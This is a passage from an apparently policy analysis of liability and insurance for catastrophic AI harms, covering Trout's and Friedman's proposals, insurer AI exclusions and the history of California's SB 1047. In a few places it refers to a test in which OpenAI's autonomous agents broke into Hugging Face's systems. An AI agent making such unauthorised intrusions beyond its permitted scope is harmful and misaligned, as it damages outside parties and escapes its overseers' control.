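Legislators can also wait for a disaster and then limit what the companies owe. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability at the insurance they already had, about $1.5 billion per aircraft. It later extended similar protection to aircraft makers, airports and others, but not to the security firms that had screened the passengers.

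Congress also created a fund that paid about $7 billion of public money to the injured and the families of the dead. Those who accepted the money gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97% of the families of the dead took part, and the plaintiffs before Judge Hellerstein were among the few who sued instead.

This compensated most families quickly, but the airlines had given nothing in advance for the protection. AI developers that expect a similar rescue have less reason to be careful now. Trout and colleagues argue that a government that commits itself before a disaster can demand something in exchange, such as security measures or contributions to a fund.

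### Trout's proposal

Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, made the most direct case for copying the nuclear rules. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply them only to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or what was harmed, such as a power grid. For these events, a developer's liability would be:

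- strict, so that neither the developer's care nor most kinds of carelessness by the victim would be a defence;
- exclusive, so that victims could claim only against the developer;
- limited by a cap, with compulsory insurance.

If a novice used a model to kill 2,000 people in a biological attack that met the definition, the families would still have to prove that the model contributed, but not that the developer was careless. The Hugging Face breach might also qualify because it could easily have been catastrophic, but the losses were small, so there would be little to claim.

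Trout thinks that without a cap, insurance would be too expensive and would discourage responsible companies as well as reckless ones. But a cap would conflict with the punitive damages Weil proposes. An $80 billion award for a near-miss could use up the whole fund, leaving nothing to compensate victims if the catastrophe it was meant to prevent still happened.

### A $55 billion fund

Suppose five developers each carry $1 billion of insurance and each promise up to $10 billion more after a disaster. If victims can draw on all five policies, the fund holds $55 billion. Under the nuclear rules, only the responsible developer's policy would pay, which would leave $51 billion. With the larger fund, two disasters would turn out like this:

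| Loss | Insurance pays | Developers pay afterwards | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion ($3 billion each) | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $50 billion ($10 billion each) | $945 billion |

After the smaller disaster, every victim receives full compensation, even if the responsible developer is a start-up worth only $5 billion. After the larger one, victims receive compensation for 5.5% of their losses and bear the rest themselves unless they have their own insurance or taxpayers help.

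Even the $50 billion depends on the developers being able to raise it. A disaster that made investors doubt the whole AI industry could ruin several developers just when they owed the fund money. Reactor owners are more likely to be able to pay because people keep buying electricity after an accident.

### Does the cap weaken deterrence?

The usual objection to a cap is that a company takes less care when it has less to lose. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits a company's losses, so forgiving part of a $1 trillion debt changes nothing for a start-up worth $5 billion.

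That is correct for the start-up, but not for a large developer. In the earlier example, halving a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of disaster was worth $250 million a year to a developer with $500 billion, because it stood to lose everything. If it could lose only its $10 billion share, the same precaution would be worth $5 million a year, so the cap would remove 98% of the incentive.

Trout would avoid this by setting the cap well above what developers can pay and making them insure up to it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that commercial insurers could provide one company with at most about $20 billion of cover, while the net assets of companies like Alphabet and Microsoft are in the hundreds of billions. A cap low enough to insure would therefore be far below what large developers could pay, so the proposal works much better for start-ups.

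In his 2024 paper, Trout added that a cap far above $200 billion probably wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them do less. But getting companies to do less of a dangerous activity is one of Weil's main reasons for wanting strict liability.

By 2025 he no longer thought that limited assets were the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, and thought the race for market share and founders' overconfidence mattered more. If he is right, raising or removing the cap would also achieve less than one would expect from the arithmetic.

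### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme that would preserve more of liability's deterrent effect than a nuclear-style cap. Normally, the developer that caused the catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and only then would its rivals cover the remainder. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set the rivals' shares, so riskier companies would pay more. The proposal is modeled on the funds that American states use to pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

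If the developer worth $500 billion caused the $1 trillion disaster, it would lose everything and the other four would owe the remaining $500 billion between them. Victims would receive full compensation if those four could pay. But even a careful company might owe $125 billion for a rival's mistake, and without a cap it might go bankrupt too.

Friedman sees that exposure as an advantage, because companies would watch each other and share safety tools. He suggests an exemption from competition law so they could cooperate. He also accepts that bankrupting a developer could be dangerous if a less scrupulous company bought its technology, so he would consider making rivals pay earlier and treating their payments as loans.

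Trout has some evidence against relying on this pressure. Reactor owners became responsible for each other's accidents in 1975, but they didn't set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The comparison is a little unfair to Friedman, since the scheme was then four years old and each owner risked only $5 million per reactor. Developers would take a possible $125 billion bill much more seriously. Trout would rather have them form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and pay premiums before anything goes wrong.

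*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for losses that no insurer or industry fund could cover. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run. If a run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, the $945 billion that the fund can't pay would add $945 million to the fee. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer about $473 million, nearly twice what it was worth under unlimited liability. The fee creates a stronger incentive because the developer pays it while still solvent.

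The difficulty is estimating the risk. The government once charged reactor owners for its nuclear cover according to each plant's power output, which, as Trout points out, gave them no reason to run a plant more safely. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, but disregard a developer's own answer when setting its fee, which removes the most obvious reason to lie. He would also pay bonuses for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty if people expect most of the others to be honest. The bonuses can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share, and nobody will learn the true risk of a catastrophe in time to check the estimates.

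### How similar are reactors and models?

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so a shared fund would be easy to organise, but five companies would spread a loss less widely than the owners of 95 American reactors. Each of those reactors has a licensed owner and a fixed location, whereas AI models can be copied. If someone steals a model's weights or downloads published ones and causes a disaster, the law must either make the original developer pay for a system it no longer controls or leave the victims outside the scheme.

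The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse or revoke a reactor's licence, and Congress capped liability knowing that a regulator would still supervise the owners. Until AI developers have a similar regulator, a cap would weaken one of the few pressures on them. Legislators could instead offer the cap only to developers that follow safety rules.

Engineers can divide a reactor accident into steps, such as a pump failing and a valve sticking, and estimate how likely each step is. A 1975 government study put the chance of serious core damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but Trout reports that later evidence from real incidents pointed to a much higher risk. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for an AI catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) adds that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify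 their claims.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every nuclear company, which gave them all a reason to improve the worst plants. Trout expects an AI disaster to have the same effect. But AI developers may have less reason to cooperate. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and could help each other without losing customers, while an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident.

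The largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is that AI's worst case could cost far more. A reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, and even Fukushima's compensation was in the tens of billions of dollars. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that AI could help someone release a worse virus. The $55 billion fund would cover about 0.3% of a $16 trillion loss.

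Congress also wanted the nuclear cap to attract investors to an industry they were avoiding. That reason hardly applies to AI, since investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it without any cap. Legislators could therefore ask developers for much more than insurance in return for a cap, including fees that rise with the risk and full liability for whichever company causes the disaster.

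## Would insurers cover the risk and police it?

Several proposals to make developers liable for catastrophes would also require them to carry insurance, so that there is money to pay victims even if the developer has none. Many scholars also hope that insurers would make developers safer. Before anything goes wrong, an insurer that could lose $2 billion has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards, charge more if they are weak and refuse cover if they are hopeless.

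Insurance would also affect developers that underestimate the danger because, as Trout argued in 2024, they would have to pay premiums now for a disaster they don't expect.

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. If tests showed that a new model gave novices real help with a biological attack, its developer might need $20 billion of cover, up from $1 billion for its last model. If no insurer would sell that much, the developer would have to delay the release. Weil would prefer the policy to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets, so that those assets stay at risk. Tying cover to capabilities, like liability itself, gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, so outsiders would have to run the tests.

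### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers look for risks that are limited in size, strike policyholders independently and occur with a frequency that can be estimated. They also need a way to prevent moral hazard, which is when policyholders become careless because they are insured.

**Frequency.** No AI catastrophe has happened, so insurers have no record of losses to work from, though this doesn't always stop them from pricing a risk. Trout (2025) compares how insurers handled several rare disasters. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not, and took heavy losses. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with poor data,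 but not one they never thought of. AI-assisted biological attacks are at least a recognised danger. But cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding the worst events, so their record is weaker evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe than it seems.

**Independence.** Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If every loss would come from a fault in one model that all the businesses use, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks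 from corporate policies*. Insuring the developers directly doesn't help much, because there are too few of them to spread the risk.

**Size.** An insurer can cap its own losses by writing a limit into the policy, but others still bear any loss above that limit. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

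**Moral hazard.** Insurers can counter carelessness by giving discounts for precautions, but policy limits keep those discounts small. In the earlier example, a precaution costing $2 billion a year halved a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. An insurer that had sold $20 billion of cover, about the most that Trout thinks one company could buy, would expect the precaution to save it $10 million a year (0.0005 × $20 billion). A discount of that size wouldn't persuade the developer to spend $2 billion a year.

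The discount matters more when managers are too optimistic. Those who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 valued the precaution at $2.5 million a year. With the discount they would value it at $12.5 million, so they would accept a $10 million precaution that they had refused before. If a precaution cost more than $12.5 million, the insurer would have to make it a condition of cover.

### What insurers sell now

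Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI. If such a policy covers an AI loss anyway, insurers call the cover "silent". Trout expects a developer's general liability policy to pay for some physical injuries, and its errors-and-omissions policy to pay when an AI agent gives a customer wrong information or writes faulty code. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

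Catastrophes are different. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

Insurers have started to exclude AI as well. Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* cites a late 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's exclusion would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

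In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for them. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. aicentral's *The coverage gap* explains that Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. In the hospital case, a developer with the broader exclusion would probably get nothing from its general liability policy for the eleven deaths, but could still claim if it had the narrower one.

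Verisk also drafted an exclusion for punitive damages, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). California and New York already forbid companies to insure against punitive damages. These limits are a problem for Weil, who wants insurers to take account of catastrophic risk but would make companies pay for that risk through punitive damages. A statute adopting his plan would have to make those damages insurable.

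Specialist cover exists, but the sums are small. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, 1/400 of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the ceiling. Start-ups such as Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sell AI insurance. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

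The leading developers have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, but disclose little about the policies' limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft can also use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive moves money within the group, so it adds no outside judgement about the risk.

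### After the agents' break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face showed that the victim's insurance might pay even if the developer's does not. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis from December, expects a typical cyber policy to cover the victim of an autonomous attack, because such policies cover unauthorised access by a person or a program. The developer's cyber policy might not pay, particularly if the agent was acting outside the developer's systems. Its errors-and-omissions policy would generally pay only if the developer had committed a wrongful act. Insurers could also rely on exclusions for "expected or intended" injury, according to National Law Review's *Rogue AI*, though the ordinary rules for interpreting policies favour the policyholder.

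An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. Even if Hugging Face never sues OpenAI, an insurer might, but it would face the same economic-loss rule.

The exclusions are spreading. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, has seen more and more insurers file to use the Verisk forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). Verisk has since said it is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on the exclusion.

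Insurers first paid for cyberattacks under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded the attacks, then sold separate cover. Fenwick, a law firm, thinks AI insurance may be following the same path. But most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so a larger AI insurance market may not cover catastrophes either.

### Trout's case for insurers as regulators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which Trout wrote while working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. His test is to look for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, then ask whether insurers could increase that care by more than their cover reduces it.

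Trout sees little need for compulsory insurance against everyday product faults, since a chatbot that keeps making mistakes loses customers. He thinks insurers have much more to correct when it comes to catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. He cites the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that a developer pays the whole cost of a safety breakthrough that its rivals can copy.

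Insurers make the most effort to make customers safer when they have a few large customers, high policy limits and specialist staff. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Competition can discourage this effort, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may then lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

Trout's best historical example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Trout concedes that it was already insuring operators when Three Mile Island melted down. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself. The institute also inspects plants, and the industry later tied its work to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only operators that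 belong to the institute. The institute once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by showing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

Two of the studies he cites measure the effect of insurance on accidents. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that when Texas made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover environmental damage, about 6% left the market at once. These were mostly small firms, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records. Well blowouts and groundwater contamination then fell sharply. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied underground fuel tanks and found that replacing a state clean-up fund with private insurance cut leaks by more than 20%. These are good results, but the insurers had data from thousands of wells or tanks.

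Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced AI developers to buy cover, perhaps $2 billion or more each, and only for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological attacks or infrastructure failures, and developers could not use captives (insurers they own themselves). He expects insurers would charge 6–10% of the policy limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of such cover, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year.

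But Trout thinks insurers would probably refuse to sell coverage above roughly $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if developers didn't. He warns against requiring thousands of firms to each carry about $100 million in coverage for all kinds of AI harm, because insurers would then have little reason to study catastrophes.

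### Evidence that insurers often do little

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to reduce risk than their admirers claim. Monitoring is expensive, and competitors can take the benefit. Trout accepts much of this and lists several failures. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers of company directors often fail to take steps that could reduce corporate misconduct. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits.

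The most worrying evidence about insuring AI comes from cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers struggle to judge how secure a company is, and that they sometimes reduce claims by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden, which makes future attacks more likely. An AI insurer could help hide test results in the same way. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that a safety problem reported inside a company could sometimes let an insurer deny cover to the company's directors. He meant this as a way to enforce the industry's voluntary safety agreement, but it could also discourage staff from reporting problems.

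Trout replies that insurers can demand specific precautions even if they can't price them, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. They can also charge a developer by the scale of its operations, which would discourage the developer from doing too much even if the charge didn't make each model safer. Insurers can't demand a proven way to make the most capable models safe, since none exists, but they could insist on well-isolated tests and secure storage for model weights, which would have been useful in 2026.

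Trout also proposes pairing insurance with strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court, so reducing harm becomes the better way to cut claims. Under negligence, courts compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low.

### When private cover runs out

A mutual would let developers pool their money, lend it their engineers and share what they learn. But developers would also control the mutual that insures them, so they could agree to keep premiums low and inspections lenient, especially if they all believed the risk was small. Trout would require the mutual to hold a high rating for financial strength, which should limit underpricing. The nuclear industry's mutual also has the backing of a strong regulator, which an AI mutual would lack.

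Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. Investors put up, say, $500 million, which a trustee holds. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to the company or insurer that issued the bond. If it doesn't, investors get their money back with generous interest. Alphabet used such bonds to cover earthquake risk in 2020, but the whole market was worth only about $50 billion at the end of 2024. Investors like these bonds partly because earthquakes have little effect on share prices, whereas an AI disaster could wipe out the money in the bonds and lower share prices at the same time.

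The trigger for payment is also hard to choose. If the bond pays according to actual losses, the developer has less reason to limit them, and investors can't inspect its laboratory. A fixed trigger avoids this problem, but a disaster can fail to meet its conditions. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people had died in a second country.

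Some industry officials want the American government to back AI insurance, as it does terrorism insurance. Insurers stopped offering affordable terrorism cover after September 11, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer it and the government to share their losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. The whole programme has a yearly limit of $100 billion. An insurer with $10 billion in those premiums and $12 billion in terrorism claims would pay $4 billion, and the government would pay $8 billion.

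The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection. It can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, but careful and careless companies both pay it. Copying the programme for AI would make cover easier to buy, but it would give developers little extra reason to be safe unless the government also charged a fee based on each developer's risk. The existing programme wouldn't pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face because it covers only acts by people trying to coerce the public or influence the government.

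## What did California's SB 1047 make developers liable for, and why did it fail?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a simpler measure than compulsory insurance. The bill would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those that didn't. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced it that February. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, but California and New York later enacted weaker laws on the same subject.

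### Which models, and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

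The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which a covered model or a copy of one had to cause or "materially enable". It listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime;
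- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether the hospital attack's eleven deaths were enough. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. OpenAI has since made a similar argument about public information in the Florida State University case.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents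 to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

The release rules also applied when a developer used a model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. They would have covered an agent doing research inside the company, but probably not the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would still have had the duties that began before training, including the duty to secure the model.

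### What the Attorney General could recover

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove that a developer violated the bill, usually by failing to take reasonable care. This was not strict liability, which Wiener said he had rejected. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, but rigorous investigation would have counted somewhat in the developer's favor.

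The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for each later violation. The bill covered only models for which that cost exceeded $100 million. For a model just over that threshold, the limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

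The state could collect these penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be "critical". In the hospital case, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer was careless about critical harm and that this led to the deaths. Eleven deaths, or even one, would have been enough for a penalty.

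A $10 million penalty is a tenth of the families' $100 million loss. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages under existing California rules, which require malice, oppression or fraud. The bill would have sent penalties to a state law-enforcement fund, but it did not specify who would receive the damages. It also did not require developers to carry insurance, so nothing in it ensured that they could pay them.

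SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard the corporate structure of affiliated companies and hold them jointly and severally liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged that structure to limit liability and it would frustrate recovery. This could have kept a developer from avoiding payment by releasing a dangerous model through a thinly funded subsidiary. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under it to customers.

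The Attorney General could sometimes have acted before harm occurred, by seeking penalties for an imminent risk or an injunction against any violation. If tests showed that a model gave novices real help with a biological attack, and the developer planned to release it with a weak filter, the state could have tried to stop the release. It would not have had to prove a public nuisance, as California must now do in its suit against OpenAI.

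SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue, but it preserved their existing rights. The hospital patients' families could still have sued for negligence and used a violation of the bill as evidence of carelessness.

### What changed, and who asked for it

Wiener had already narrowed the bill by the summer. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a public letter to a start-up incubator and a venture capital firm, he explains that he added the $100 million threshold to exempt start-ups.

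The most important changes to the bill came on 15 August. Wiener said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had refused to support the bill as it stood but offered to do so if Wiener made a long list of changes.

**The standard of care.** Earlier versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe. Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked for a definition of the phrase. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which tests could give such assurance, and proposed that courts consider a developer's safety protocol when judging whether it had taken "reasonable care". Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the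 ordinary standard in negligence law. The change made it clearer that a careful developer would not be liable just because its precautions failed.

The original bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener correctly replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Anthropic thought the bill could achieve its aims without this penalty, and the August amendments removed it.

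The bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. Anthropic warned that an agency with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models might impose rules that didn't work. Wiener dropped the division but gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. He kept a supervisory board and enlarged it from five members to nine.

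**Enforcement before harm.** Anthropic complained that the state could seek large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. Three weeks earlier, Wiener had told Y Combinator and a16z that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. Anthropic's reading seems to have been right, because Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's co-sponsors, describes limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk as a change. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, because the state could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill. Calvin responded that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

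The final bill kept the clause on companies that organise themselves to avoid liability. In its letter, Anthropic did not ask Wiener to change the clause, and Calvin's summary lists no amendment to it.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Some early sympathisers were angry. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in Tech Policy Press that industry lobbying had turned the bill from a watchdog into a lapdog. The Attorney General could still recover damages after a disaster, so the criticism was too harsh on that point, but the state did lose the power to fine a careless developer before the danger became imminent.

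### Did it punish developers for what users did?

Under the version of the bill that the legislature passed, a developer that took reasonable care and followed the bill's other rules would not have been liable. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) was therefore wrong to accuse the bill of imposing liability "regardless of culpability". The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition that included the trade group NetChoice, made a better objection, which was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

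Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, worried most about misuse by third parties. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Meta vice president Rob Sherman argued in a June letter that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, and that this would discourage them from releasing open models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his objection that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required.

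Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener with a similar argument (Lofgren, 2024). She predicted that developers would stop publishing models, which would hurt the small companies that rely on them. She also cited a federal report from July 2024 that recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

Anthropic's July letter explains why a model's developer might bear more responsibility for misuse than makers of other tools. A court wouldn't hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer can't realistically stop him from using its laptop. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help. The argument is good when applied to closed models but weaker for open ones, since users can remove that training.

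*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) corrected Lofgren's claim that SB 1047 would require developers to have a "kill switch" for every model. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. The August amendments also made clear that a developer was not responsible if its model had not materially helped the attacker.

But a developer planning an open release would still have had to test what people could do after modifying the model. If the model could substantially help with biological attacks once its safeguards were removed, the developer might have had to withhold the weights. Lofgren was right that the bill could restrict open release, but wrong to imply that developers would have to pay for every misuse. In 2024 she could say that there was little evidence of models contributing to mass casualties or weapons, but OpenAI's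 later warnings about biological misuse have strengthened the case for restricting open release in this way.

The bill's definition of a copy also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It expressly included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, although an attacker could remove safeguards for far less. A court could still have found that the original model materially enabled the harm, but the wording would have given Meta grounds to dispute liability.

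SB 1047 would have added to existing law, though its supporters sometimes undersold this. Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size, and that his bill created much narrower liability. He was right that negligence law applies to more models and allows more people to sue. But a judge could still reject a negligence suit, as courts did in the fertiliser cases, whereas SB 1047 would have created a statutory duty to guard against models that "materially enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic recognised this in its August letter, praising the bill for clarifying that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable harm by others.

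### Academics, Congress and OpenAI

AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it, and in August they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called it the bare minimum. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it because developers can't predict every use of their models and because she thought it would harm open-source development and academic research.

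Lofgren also objected that the bill based liability on safety standards that didn't exist yet. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They also thought the bill focused too much on extreme and hypothetical dangers.

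Wiener answered that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards would never act, and that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades. The change to reasonable care partly met Lofgren's objection, since a developer would only have had to do what a careful company could do with available knowledge. Developers would still have found it hard to predict what a jury would accept.

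On the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that rules on frontier models affect national security and competition with China, so they should come from the federal government. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, and that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly. In its letter, OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons, though not to the reasonable-care standard, the penalties or the damages.

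### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives slightly different totals for these last two votes, 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. On either count, the Assembly fell short of the 54 votes needed to override a veto.

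Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives two main reasons. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

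His first point is fair, but the obvious remedy was to cover more models, which would have worried start-ups even more. In his second point, he overlooks what makes a general-purpose model dangerous. The same model can draft emails for one user and attack a hospital for another, and its developer must choose safeguards before knowing who the users will be.

In his veto message, Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a law for California alone "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He didn't mention liability or suggest that the damages or penalties were too harsh, though the dispute over liability helped build the opposition and may have influenced him.

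### What California and New York passed instead

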